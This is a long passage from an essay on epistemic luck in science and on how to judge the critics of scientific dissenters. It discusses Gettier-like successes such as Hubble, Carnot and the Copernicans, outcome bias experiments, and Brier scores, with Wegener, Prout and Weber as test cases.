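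The man in the square has epistemic luck because his belief is true but the method that produced it is unreliable. Other kinds of luck don't count against a belief. The encyclopedia describes a bank teller who sees a robber's mask slip and recognises the bank's president. She was lucky to get the evidence, but not to be right once she had it. Karl Jansky, the radio engineer who picked up a hiss from the centre of the Galaxy, had the same kind of luck as the teller.

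According to Turri, in *Experimental Epistemology and “Gettier” Cases*, people outside philosophy treat some Gettier cases as plain ignorance and others as plain knowledge. For judging a dissenter, though, whether he had "knowledge" matters less than whether his method was reliable.

### Flawed methods that worked

In the story of the clock, a narrator tells us that the clock has stopped and that it is noon anyway. Scientists have no such narrator. John Norton, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, proposes a substitute in his 2025 draft and in a longer one, *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress* (2026). Scientists at the next stage of a science judge which of the earlier stage's results were true and which of its methods were sound. These judgements are fallible too, but they are the best available.

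A clock stopped at twelve is right for two of the day's 1,440 minutes, so someone who looks at it at a random moment has a 1 in 720 chance of reading the correct time. There is no obvious way to calculate a scientist's chance of being right, so luck in science has to be judged some other way. Niels Bohr, for example, applied nineteenth-century physics inconsistently in his 1913 theory of the atom, and some of its main results survived. Norton asks what range of possibilities one would use to calculate the chance of that.

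The philosopher Duncan Pritchard counts a true belief as lucky if the same belief, formed in the same way, would have been false in nearly all of the possible worlds most like ours. Norton distrusts this definition because a creative philosopher could choose the worlds to suit the verdict. He looks instead at the actual record of the method that produced the belief. If the method produced many results that later scientists judged false, there was no good reason to expect a true one from it, and a true one counts as a Gettier-like case.

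Norton does not think that such successes are pure accidents. In each of his examples, a sound part of the method produced the true result, although the scientist could not have known which part it was. He calls this part the "unanticipated saving factor".

#### Hubble's distances

In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distances. His constant of proportionality was 500 km per second for each megaparsec, a unit of about 3.3 million light years. The modern value is roughly 70. Hubble's was too high because his distances were badly wrong. He had distances he considered reliable and independent for only 24 of the 46 galaxies in his analysis, and even those were mistaken. They depended on Cepheids, pulsating stars whose true brightness astronomers thought they knew. The dimmer a star of known brightness looks, the further away it is. But there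 are two types of Cepheid, and Hubble had assumed the wrong one.

Hubble's law survived because his distances were all wrong by nearly the same factor. Suppose he put two galaxies at 1 and 2 megaparsecs, receding at 500 and 1,000 km per second. If both distances are too small by a factor of 7, the galaxies are really at 7 and 14 megaparsecs. The second is still twice as far away and twice as fast, and the constant falls from 500 to about 71 km per second per megaparsec. If the first distance were too small by a factor of 7 and the second by a factor of 3, the galaxies would be at 7 and 6 megaparsecs, and the faster one would be nearer, contrary to the law.

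Hubble's conclusion therefore survived because his distances were all wrong by nearly the same factor. Norton simplifies the history by attributing this to there being only one other type of Cepheid, so that a single recalibration corrected everything. The mix-up over Cepheids accounts for only about a factor of two. Astronomers found the rest of the error later, for instance when they discovered that some of the "brightest stars" Hubble had used in distant galaxies were glowing clouds of gas. Several unrelated errors had to combine into a nearly constant factor, so Hubble was luckier than Norton suggests.

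#### Carnot's engine

The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the work any engine can get from a given amount of heat has a limit, which depends only on the temperatures of the hot body supplying the heat and the cold body receiving it. This became a foundation of thermodynamics. But Carnot thought that heat was a substance, caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. He believed that an engine produced work by letting caloric pass from the hot body to the cold one, and that all of it arrived. In fact the engine turns some of the heat into work, and only the rest reaches the cold body.

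An example with a hot body at 500 K and a cold one at 300 K (temperatures measured from absolute zero) illustrates his reasoning. For every 100 joules of heat it takes in, the best possible engine does 40 joules of work and discharges 60. This engine is reversible, so 40 joules of work will run it backwards and return 100 joules to the hot body. A better engine that got 50 joules of work from the same 100 could drive the reversible engine backwards and have 10 joules to spare.

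Carnot would have said that the better engine delivers 100 joules of caloric to the cold body and the reversed engine takes 100 back out. The only change would be 10 joules of work from nowhere, which is impossible, so there can be no better engine. Under the correct theory of heat, the better engine delivers 50 joules to the cold body and the reversed engine removes 60. The 10 joules of work come from the cold body's heat, so energy is conserved and Carnot's argument fails. His conclusion still holds because of the second law of thermodynamics, by which no machine can turn heat from a single body entirely into work and change nothing else.

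The argument keeps the same structure when its premise about heat is replaced, and Norton names this as a saving factor. He adds that the false premise helped. Anyone who believed that engines convert heat into work would naturally have assumed that a perfect engine converts all of it, and would have seen no need for a cold body in the analysis. Carnot included a cold body because he thought caloric was conserved and had to flow out of the engine.

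#### Dalton's atoms

Norton's other examples are James Bradley on the apparent shift of stars caused by the Earth's motion, Dalton on atoms, J. J. Thomson on the electron, Bohr, and Einstein on general relativity. Dalton matters here because chemists kept his theory and dropped Prout's, though his methods were arguably no better. His rule that atoms combine in the simplest possible ratios led him to think that water contains one atom of hydrogen for each atom of oxygen, and he pictured a gas as a neat pile of particles wrapped in caloric.

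But Norton also counts among Dalton's lasting truths the claim that each element consists of identical atoms, which isotopes show to be false. He attributes Dalton's success largely to timing, arguing that once Lavoisier had published a sound list of elements, the first chemist to give them atoms was bound to succeed. That is plausible, but timing is not a part of Dalton's method that happened to work, so the example fits the definition of a saving factor poorly.

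Norton says he was astonished at how many cases he found. But he selected famous discoveries, so his list doesn't show how often an unreliable method leads to a true conclusion. To estimate that, we would also need to count the forgotten results of equally unreliable methods, and there must be far more of those.

### Were the early Copernicans lucky?

Copernicus published his theory that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun in 1543. By 1600 Kepler and Galileo had both accepted it, though neither had yet made the discoveries that later supported it. Many historians and philosophers think they were right by luck. Vincenzo Crupi, a philosopher at the University of Turin, reviews and disputes this view in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

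The case for luck starts from Duhem's point about experiments. With suitable extra assumptions, astronomers could derive every major fact then known about the heavens from a theory with a moving Earth or from one with a stationary Earth. In Ptolemy's system, from the second century, each planet moved on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved round the Earth on a larger circle. In Tycho Brahe's later system, the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth. Astronomers could not decide by observation between these systems and Copernicus's, so on this view nobody had an objective reason to choose his.

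Duhem concluded in 1908 that logic had been on the side of Cardinal Bellarmine and Pope Urban VIII, not Kepler and Galileo. Thomas Kuhn wrote in 1957 that the greater harmony of Copernicus's system could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup of mathematical astronomers", who happened to be right. In a 2010 book, Maurice Finocchiaro used the phrase "right for the wrong reasons" for the Copernicans.

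In 1975 Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued the opposite. They accepted that both theories could be made to fit the facts, but thought that a fact supports a theory more strongly if nobody had to adjust the theory to fit it. The best example is the way planets sometimes appear to go backwards. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every 780 days it stops, moves westwards for a couple of months and then resumes its course. Ptolemy reproduced this by choosing the right speed for Mars's epicycle. Copernicus's system needs no such choice, because the Earth, on a faster inner orbit, overtakes Mars every 780 days. Mars then seems to slip backwards, as a slower car does when seen from a car passing it.

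The theory also requires Mars to go backwards when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, because that is where it is when the Earth passes it, and it does. Jupiter and Saturn move more slowly than Mars, so the Earth catches up with them again in little more than a year. They should therefore go backwards more often than Mars, and they do, about every 399 and 378 days respectively.

Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that astronomers had been trying to explain the backward motion for centuries. Copernicus certainly meant his theory to account for it, so it failed Zahar's own test, which counts only facts that a theory was not built to fit. Thomason accepted that just one of the main facts passed, the lengths of the backward loops. He also complained that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho.

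Crupi answers the first complaint by removing Copernicus's intentions from the test. On his account an observed fact F strongly supports a theory T if three conditions hold:

- F follows from T together with some other observed fact, E.
- F does not follow from T alone.
- E and F are logically independent of each other.

For Mars, T is the bare claim that the planets circle the Sun in a certain order, E might be the time between Mars's passages behind the Sun, and F is how often Mars appears to go backwards. The second condition excludes theories that have the fact built in, though one might expect a theory to get more credit for implying a fact unaided. A complete Ptolemaic system, with the speed of every epicycle set from observation, implies F without any E, but only because someone built F into it. Crupi compares the approach to fitting a statistical model to half the data and testing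 it on the other half.

He finds nine facts that pass the test for Copernicus's basic claims but not for Ptolemy's. The count is slightly high, because two pairs of these facts are each a single connection derived in both directions. For example, he derives how often Mercury and Venus go backwards from the times between their conjunctions with the Sun, and then does the reverse. But seven connections are still more than a clever mathematician could expect to get by accident.

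It also matters whether Kepler and Galileo relied on these reasons, since someone who ignores good evidence and guesses correctly is still lucky. In 1581 the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius dismissed Copernicus's success, arguing that true conclusions can follow from false premises and that a man as ingenious as Copernicus could be expected to find some that worked. Kepler seems to answer him in his first major book, published in 1596, where he says that a Copernican can "infer one phenomenon from another". This is close to Crupi's test. Galileo's reasons are less clear. He wrote to Kepler that Copernicus's theory explained many natural effects, and he may already have been thinking of the tides, which he later wrongly took as proof that the Earth moves.

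Crupi's treatment of Tycho is less convincing. He classes Tycho's system as a variant of Ptolemy's, whose basic claim is only that the planets go round the Earth in some combination of a few circles. Little follows from so vague a claim. But Tycho's distinctive idea was that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. If that is the basic claim, his theory passes the test on all nine facts, because the Earth, the Sun and the planets are in the same positions relative to one another as in Copernicus's system. The nine facts were therefore good evidence that the planets circle the Sun but no evidence that the Earth does, so the early Copernicans may well have been right about the Earth by luck.

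#### The trouble with Aristarchus

Crupi himself raises a further difficulty. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Greek astronomers already knew the nine facts. If these facts made the theory better than its rivals, competent astronomers should have preferred it, but most historians think they ignored it.

Crupi's preferred solution is to deny that later Greek astronomers rejected Aristarchus's theory. The physicist and historian Lucio Russo argues that they, including Hipparchus, accepted and developed it, and that it disappeared during a long break in astronomical research before Ptolemy. Almost none of their astronomical writing survives, so Russo looks for traces in authors who were not scientists. The Roman philosopher Seneca, for example, reports people who say that planets only seem to go backwards, much as a ship under full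 sail can seem to stand still. Most historians of science don't accept Russo's account. It also has to explain why Ptolemy did not revive the theory, and Russo's answer is that Ptolemy had incomplete sources. Another historian, Christián Carman, thinks instead that Aristarchus's theory differed from Copernicus's in important ways.

A simpler answer may be that the nine facts were not all the evidence. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and nobody detected this until the nineteenth century. The shift is tiny because the stars are so far away, but an astronomer who doubted that they could be so distant had reason to doubt that the Earth moved. He could have accepted that the theory explained the planets neatly and still rejected it.

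### Which part of the method was sound?

Norton does not discuss Prout, Weber or Wegener. To apply his test to them, we would ask which parts of their methods were sound and whether those parts produced the true result.

Wegener had the best case of the three. The coastlines and the traces of ice were sound evidence for drift, and so were the fossils once he had ruled out sunken land bridges. The forces he proposed and the longitude measurements gave it no sound support. Anyone who believed in drift only because of the 1927 longitudes was right by luck, like the man looking at the stopped clock.

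It is doubtful that Wegener himself was lucky, though this depends on what counts as his method. If it was everything in his book taken together, the method was unreliable, since it also gave a speed for Greenland's drift that was a thousand times too high. If each argument was a separate method, some were good, and being right on good evidence isn't luck. The second description seems fairer, because he set the arguments out separately and readers could judge them one by one. He could not tell that the longitude measurements, which he trusted most, would prove wrong.

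Prout's method was unreliable by Norton's standard, because it gave the right whole numbers for nitrogen and oxygen but the wrong ones for chlorine, sodium and potassium. But most light elements consist almost entirely of one isotope, so a chemist who expected whole numbers and rounded his measurements would often have been right.

Hubble's saving factor preserved the law he had announced, but Prout's preserved only a weaker claim, that atomic weights are related to whole numbers in some way, and his own measurements were too rough to support even that. William Crookes is a closer match to the stopped-clock case than Prout. In 1886 he guessed that atomic weights might be averages, which was correct as he stated it, but the experiments he did to support it had nothing to do with isotopes.

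Nothing about Weber's coincidences supported his conclusion. One part of his procedure, the comparison of time-shifted records, was sound, but it did not produce his result. With a fixed threshold and correct clocks, it would probably have shown that he had detected nothing.

Strictly speaking, Weber is not a case of epistemic luck. He had good reason, from general relativity, for his true belief that gravitational waves exist, and his belief that his bars had detected them was false. If anyone was lucky, it was people who doubted general relativity and came to believe in the waves because of his 1969 paper.

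### What the credit is for

Norton thinks discoverers with Gettier-like successes deserve credit. They worked responsibly with the best methods of their time, and later scientists could repair the argument once they had the result. He does not think it matters whether their beliefs met a philosopher's definition of knowledge.

Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that science progresses exactly when it accumulates knowledge. A true belief without adequate justification is not knowledge, so on his view it is not progress. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, a survey of the debate, describes Bird's main example. The French physicist René Blondlot believed he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays, from faint visual impressions that he arguably had reason to know were unreliable. N-rays do not exist, but Bird says that even if they did, it would be wrong to call Blondlot's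 "discovery" scientific progress.

There is some evidence that most people share this intuition, though some philosophers have tried to explain it away. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that justification is valuable only as a means of reaching the truth and is not itself part of progress. Dellsén thinks we hesitate to call Blondlot's imaginary success progress because we disapprove of how he got there. His counterexample is Einstein's 1905 explanation of why tiny particles suspended in a liquid jiggle. It relied on a theory of heat that was still highly speculative, yet it is hard to deny that it was progress.

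Einstein had stronger evidence than Blondlot, and his explanation also gave other physicists something definite to test. Even if N-rays had been real, Blondlot's impressions would not have helped anyone find them. This suggests that a true but poorly supported claim earns credit according to what others could do with it.

When a theory is false as a whole, Bird looks for a weaker claim that follows from it, is true, and has enough support to count as knowledge. Wegener's theory implies that the southern continents were once joined, which meets these conditions or at least comes close. Weber's coincidences and Prout's gas densities yield no such claim. So even on Bird's stricter view, Wegener contributed something that the other two did not.

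*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a prediction can come true and still deserve no credit. In its example, a fencer predicts that she will win a bout, loses fourteen touches in a row, and wins because her opponent is disqualified for brutality. Even if she had been leading by fourteen touches when her opponent was disqualified for throwing his mask, the author recommends resisting the temptation to count the prediction as a success and making two predictions in future, one about the score and one about who wins. A commenter replies that the score is itself evidence about who was likely to win, so the forecast in the second case was a good one however the bout ended.

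Splitting the claim also helps in judging the dissenters, and credit for the guess, the evidence and the research that followed can go to different people. How much credit a guess deserves depends on how specific it was and how many others were making it. Many chemists shared Prout's idea of a common matter, and the part that was his own, that hydrogen was the unit, was false. Wegener's idea was far more definite. Few of Weber's colleagues shared his idea that somebody could soon build an instrument to detect gravitational waves.

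Wegener deserves a good deal of credit for his evidence, Prout very little and Weber none. The order is nearly reversed if we judge them by the research they prompted. Weber's claims drew many physicists into the search for gravitational waves, and Prout's hypothesis kept chemists measuring atomic weights for most of a century.

Credit for setting off research does not depend on being right, even by luck. Rowbottom argues in *What scientific progress is not* (2010) that false beliefs can promote progress, and Prout's hypothesis illustrates this. Lord Rayleigh's test of it led to the discovery of argon, and would have done so even if isotopes did not exist. A drawback of rewarding people for research that their mistakes set off is that an overstated claim may well attract more research than a careful one.

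## How to score a dismissal

The outcome of a decision is an unreliable guide to how carefully it was made, and psychologists have found that people are poor at judging the two separately once they know the outcome. Yet most people judge a dissenter's critics by how things turned out. Wegener's critics look foolish because the continents had moved, and Weber's look wise because his bars had detected nothing.

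### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 20 students read about medical decisions and rated each one from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student read two well-separated versions, one in which the man lived and one in which he died. The average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both. Over seven such pairs, decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average when they succeeded.

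The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still rated the successes higher, and so did all four students who thought they had ignored the outcome.

People judging medical cases might suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so the third experiment used gambles. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Scientists who decline to work on a fringe claim are in much the same position as the man who took the $200.

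In the fifth experiment, the losing decision was the better one. Baron asked 111 students in his course on thinking and decision-making to imagine that another student was choosing card decks for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red and half black, and the proportions of the other were unknown. In two of the four versions, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching is sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card is a reason to think that the unknown deck has more red cards than black. Yet when the other student had won, 13 participants became more willing to let him choose again and one became less willing. When he had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

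Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. The effect was larger than in the original, with the physician's decision scoring 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. Most of these participants, unlike the original students, thought that the outcome should count, and only 44 leaned towards thinking it should not. Even among those 44, the decision scored 1.71 when the patient lived and 0.96 when he died. Every participant was told the outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them.

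Baron and Hershey distinguish this effect from hindsight bias, which concerns how probable an event seems to have been. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that people who know an outcome overestimate what they would have known without being told. The two biases can work together. Fano and Macchia, who argue that rejecting continental drift in the 1930s was irrational, write that geologists "just needed to open their eyes" to the evidence, but someone who grew up with plate tectonics can't easily tell how true that is.

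Baron and Hershey give two cases in which outcomes are fair evidence about a decision. If we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision, which is why governments investigate accidents more often than successes. And if someone makes many similar decisions, the results show how good their estimates of probability are. The first case mostly doesn't apply to critics who published their arguments, as Stas, Jeffreys and Garwin did, because we can check those arguments directly. The second applies only to a long series of judgements.

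### Four separate scores

A fairer method is to ask what the critics could have known at the time, and to score four things separately:

- Their verdict on the evidence. Did they give the dissenter's observations and arguments about the weight these deserved?
- Their credence in the conclusion. How probable did they think it was, and how probable should they have thought it?
- Their decision about further work. Given the likely costs and gains, was it reasonable to stop, or to leave the question to others?
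- Their conduct. Did they answer the dissenter's best arguments, and did they treat him fairly?

A critic can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, Jeffreys was right that tidal drag and the pole-flight force could not move continents, but he was far too sure that nothing else could.

The best way to score a verdict on the evidence is by the likelihood ratio it implies. A geologist in 1930 who gave matching fossils a ratio near 1 could point to land bridges, though isostasy made this a weak defence. She had no comparable defence for giving so little weight to the traces of ice.

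The score for a dismissal should also depend on when it was made. In June 1969 hardly any physicist outside Maryland could test Weber's coincidences. Someone who gave them no weight at all that summer was right before there were good reasons to be, and was arguably as lucky as a dissenter who is right on bad evidence. By 1975 the same verdict was justified by the programming error, the four-hour clock error and the copies of Weber's bars that had detected no signal.

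Later science helps us judge a dismissal mainly by showing which assumptions to examine. The discovery of isotopes exposed the assumption that chemists had failed to question, that all atoms of an element weigh the same, but it doesn't show that a reasonable chemist of 1860 would have questioned it.

### Brier scores

Meteorologists score forecasts with a simple method that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A credence of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

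The credences in this table are invented, but they are in line with what critics of each period wrote.

| Critic | Claim | Credence | Truth | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist, 1975 | Gravitational waves exist | 0.95 | true | 0.0025 |
| Physicist, 1975 | Weber detected them | 0.02 | false | 0.0004 |
| Geologist, 1930 | The continents move | 0.1 | true | 0.81 |
| Geologist, 1930 | The pole-flight force moves them | 0.01 | false | 0.0001 |
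| Chemist, 1860 | Atomic weights are exact multiples of hydrogen's | 0.02 | false | 0.0004 |
| Chemist, 1860 | They have some simple relation to whole numbers | 0.05 | true | 0.9025 |

The physicist dismissed Weber's evidence claim but kept the conclusion, and scores well on both. The geologist scores as well as the physicist on the mechanism claim but very badly on the conclusion. A single mark for her judgement of "Wegener's theory" would average about 0.4, which describes neither judgement. The chemist's two scores show how much a score depends on the wording of the claim.

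A Brier score is itself a judgement by outcome, so a single score is open to the same objection as the ratings in Baron and Hershey's experiments. Suppose that one in ten claims like drift, with similar evidence for and against them, turns out to be true. A geologist who gives every such claim a probability of 0.1 will score 0.81 on the true ones and 0.01 on the rest, for an average of 0.09. Giving them all any other probability would produce a higher, and therefore worse, average; both 0 and 0.2 would average 0.1. Yet one time in ten, the best forecast gets a very bad score.

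The score of 0.81 therefore shows that the geologist was far from the truth, but not that she was unreasonable. To judge that, we have to compare her credence of 0.1 with the evidence available in 1930. The earlier calculation about Jeffreys's argument gave 0.17 for someone who began undecided and largely trusted him about the strength of rock, and 0.64 for someone who knew the southern rocks well. A credence of 0.1 was low but defensible for a geologist in Chicago who had never seen South Africa. It would have been hard to defend for one who had worked there.

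### A hundred fringe claims

Scores are more informative when averaged over many claims. Suppose a science receives 100 fringe claims, 5 of which are true. A critic who gives each claim a credence of 0.05 scores 0.9025 on each true claim and 0.0025 on each false one, an average of 0.0475. A critic who is certain that all 100 are false scores 1 on each true claim and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.05. Someone who tries to be open-minded by giving every claim a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25, about five times worse than either critic.

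The open-minded person can still make his record sound impressive, because he gave all five dissenters who turned out to be right ten times as much credence as the cautious critic did. But he also gave ten times as much to the 95 who were wrong, and people are unlikely to ask him about them. A list of vindicated dissenters therefore cannot show that critics should be less sceptical in general.

A critic can improve her score by looking at the evidence for each claim and telling the better claims from the worse. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.4 to each of ten promising claims and 0.01 to each of the other 90. If four of the ten are true and one of the 90 is, she averages about 0.034, an improvement on 0.0475.

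The two sceptics score almost the same, but no evidence could ever persuade the one who was certain, because Bayes' theorem multiplies odds and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would move the sceptic at 0.05 to 0.84.

People mostly hear about the dissenters who turned out to be right. Suppose that textbooks tell the stories of four of the five true claims and only two of the 95 false ones. Then two thirds of the dissenters a student reads about were right, although 95% of all dissenters were wrong. The same selection distorts the critics' record, because hardly anyone writes the history of a forgotten claim that experts correctly ignored. Weber is unusual in being famous although he was wrong, and he might be less famous if LIGO had found nothing. His neutrino claim failed just as completely, and far fewer people have heard of it.

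Supporters of a rejected claim sometimes argue that experts laughed at Wegener too. For this to be evidence in their favour, experts would have to dismiss true claims more often than false ones, and there is no reason to think they do. The argument can also be useful to people who have no interest in the truth. *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, a critique of the philosopher Miriam Solomon's book *Social Empiricism*, faults Solomon for praising dissent without considering its use as a political tool, for instance against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer.

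### When a failed search counts

When a dissenter's best evidence turns out to be wrong, we may have to consider the claim less likely than we did before seeing that evidence, because the failure to find anything better counts against the claim. The more thorough the search was, the more this failure counts.

If the initial credence in a claim is 0.2, the odds are 0.25. Researchers then do a thorough search that would find good evidence half the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. They find nothing. The probability of finding nothing is 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The odds fall to about 0.13 and the credence to about 0.12.

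A weak search might find evidence 5% of the time if the claim were true and 1% if it were false. When such a search fails, the ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and the credence falls only from 0.2 to 0.19. After five independent failures, the credence is about 0.01 if the searches were thorough and about 0.17 if they were weak.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the statisticians' slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is not literally true, and that a charitable reader should take it to mean that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. The arithmetic above supports him for weak searches but not for thorough ones. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests instead that absence typically isn't *objective* evidence, meaning evidence whose likelihoods have an objective basis. This points to a practical difficulty, because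 somebody has to estimate how often the search would have succeeded, and two reasonable people may give very different answers.

When an advocate makes a weak case, that can also amount to a failed search for better evidence. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 students to judge whether a fictional applicant, James, should get a place to study mathematics. Some read a reference from his mathematics teacher of two years, which said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. This lowered their opinion of him. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met James once a term, and they raised readers' opinion when they followed strong praise of his mathematics. On the researchers' account, silence counts against a claim when it is less probable if the claim is true than if it is false. If James were good at mathematics, his teacher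 would have known and wanted to say so, but the tutor might not have known.

This gives a way to decide what Wegener's and Weber's failures implied. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes the geologist Philip Lake's 1922 complaint that Wegener "is advocating a cause". If Lake was right, Wegener would surely have published a convincing force had he known of one. But nobody in his time knew enough about the Earth's interior to identify one, so he was like the tutor, and his silence counted only weakly against drift.

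Weber was more like the mathematics teacher. He knew his instruments better than anyone, he badly wanted a clear signal, and he made his detectors at least ten times more sensitive without getting one. That counts heavily against the strong, frequent bursts he had reported, but hardly at all against gravitational waves, because general relativity led physicists to expect waves far too weak for his bars to detect. Even if the bars had a 1% chance of detecting such waves, their failure would lower a credence of 0.95 in gravitational waves only to about 0.9495.

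### Claims worth testing

Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't settle when an improbable claim is worth testing. According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan's rule for pursuit is that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is making faster progress than its rivals at solving problems.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that progress also depends on how many people are working. General relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when few physicists studied it, and then revived strongly. If progress is treated as necessary, Laudan's rule implies that general relativity was not worth pursuing in those years. Hardly anyone in America worked on continental drift either, so a geologist there could have cited the resulting lack of progress as a reason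 to go on neglecting it.

Duerr and Fischer propose weighing the expected gain from a project against its cost, an idea they take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The expected gain depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the project is to achieve them. In its simplest form, a test is worth doing if

credence × chance that the test would succeed if the claim is true × value of success > cost

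With a credence of 0.1 in a hypothesis, a test that would confirm it half the time if it were true has a 0.05 chance of success. The test is worth doing if a success would be worth more than 20 times what the test costs. Proof that continents move was surely worth that much to geology.

A low credence is therefore a weaker reason to refuse a test than it may seem, and a test that cannot succeed is worthless even when the credence is high. The longitude measurements in Greenland had almost no chance of detecting a drift of 2 cm a year. Surveys of the ocean floor were more expensive but had a good chance of showing that the continents move.

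The formula leaves out the value of a negative result, which can be large. Duerr and Fischer mention the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists expected to be highly informative whether it found the particle or excluded it. The Danish remeasurement at Qornoq in 1936 cost little, and either result would have settled whether Greenland was moving as fast as Wegener thought.

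In Weber's case, the formula supports what physicists did. Around 1970 his claim was improbable but extremely important if true, and other groups could test it fairly cheaply with bars of their own. By 1975 physicists' credence in it had fallen perhaps tenfold, so a detection would have had to be ten times as valuable to justify building another copy of his bar. Gravitational waves themselves were still very probable, but existing bars had almost no chance of detecting them, so the sensible course was to build better detectors.

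Duerr and Fischer don't think scientists can usually reduce such decisions to a calculation, and they accept that competent people will weigh the benefits and drawbacks differently. In the case of drift, the geologists who thought nobody should work on it get the low score. Fano and Macchia draw a similar lesson and recommend that science policy support heretical research, but only minimally.

### The conduct of the critics

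Conduct needs its own score because a good Brier score can hide unfair treatment. If five of 100 fringe claims were true, a referee who rejected them all unread would score 0.05, almost as good as the critic who considered them and gave each a probability of 0.05. Hostility can even protect a critic's score by driving people away from a question, so that nobody finds out the critic was wrong.

Some of the poor conduct in the drift debate involved scientific method rather than personal attacks. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago published 18 objections to Wegener's theory in 1926. His father, also a geologist, had written a well-known paper urging scientists to consider several rival hypotheses at once. According to the philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Fano and Macchia cite, the son cared more about defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed than following his father's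 advice about method.

Some harsh criticism was legitimate. Lake accused Wegener of being blind to everything that counted against his theory, and another critic said Wegener had searched the literature selectively for support. These remarks are about the evidence, though they sound personal. If someone collects only favourable facts, the collection would look much the same whether or not his theory was true, so its likelihood ratio is lower than it appears. Lake also allowed that Wegener was a skilful advocate with an interesting case.

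*The British Reception of Alfred Wegener's Continental Drift Hypothesis* describes how some British scientists in the 1920s cautiously favoured the idea that continents move while disputing the details of Wegener's theory. They had the same books and journals as the geologists who rejected both. Comparing critics with their contemporaries is probably the best protection against outcome bias, since it shows what a person could have concluded without knowing the outcome.

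Weber's critics mostly treated him fairly. They neglected his 1976 paper, but that was more a failure to finish an argument than mistreatment. Among the chemists, Stas tested Prout's hypothesis patiently, while Berzelius insulted Thomson needlessly.

### Guessing what dead scientists believed

The main objection to this method is that the credences are guesses. Few scientists of the past stated probabilities, and the Duhem calculations about chlorine showed that a historian can reach almost any verdict by choosing the numbers.

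Fano and Macchia estimate the credence in continental drift for the 1930s, starting from 0.05, partly because geologists thought of the past as much like the present. They give likelihood ratios of 9 each to the evidence from ancient climates, fossils and matching rocks, and 2.25 to the fit of the coastlines. The evidence against drift is the lack of any direct measurement of movement, with a ratio of 1/9, and American gravity data that suited a rival picture of the crust, with a ratio of 4/9. The ratios multiply to 81, which raises the credence from 0.05 to 0.81.

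They report that small changes to the starting credence make little difference, but changes to the ratios make a large one. If climates, fossils and rocks each get a ratio of 3 instead of 9, the result is 0.14. This is not an extreme change, because land bridges could explain much of the fossil evidence. The missing measurement, however, should hardly count against a drift of a few centimetres a year, which nobody could have measured. If its ratio is 1 and the others are as Fano and Macchia have them, the result is 0.97.

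A range from 0.14 to 0.97 is too wide to determine what a geologist ought to have believed about drift. But drift was worth testing even at 0.14, so we can still judge a dismissal of further work. This is a reason to score judgments about belief and about further work separately, and to trust a score only if it holds for every credence one could reasonably assign.

What critics wrote also limits the credences we can guess for them. Jeffreys called drift "impossible", so his credence can hardly have been above 0.05, which gives a Brier score of at least 0.9. A physicist in 1975 with any credence in Weber's detection between 0.001 and 0.1 would score 0.01 or better. Garwin's letter disputed only Weber's evidence, so scoring him on the existence of the waves would require other sources.

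Also, the reasons scientists published may not be the ones that persuaded them. Pellegrini has analysed the drift debate in terms of "styles of thought", and two philosophers have replied by defending rationalist accounts. The method can test whether critics had good reasons for a verdict, but not whether those reasons persuaded them.

### The three cases

The table applies the four scores to typical critics of each dissenter, though individuals differed. The Brier scores come from the invented credences above.

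| | Prout's critics, about 1860 | Weber's critics, about 1975 | Wegener's critics, about 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the evidence | Right about Prout's own figures. Gave too little weight to the near-whole numbers in later tables. | Right. | Right about the forces, and right to doubt the longitudes. Wrong about the coastlines and the traces of ice. |
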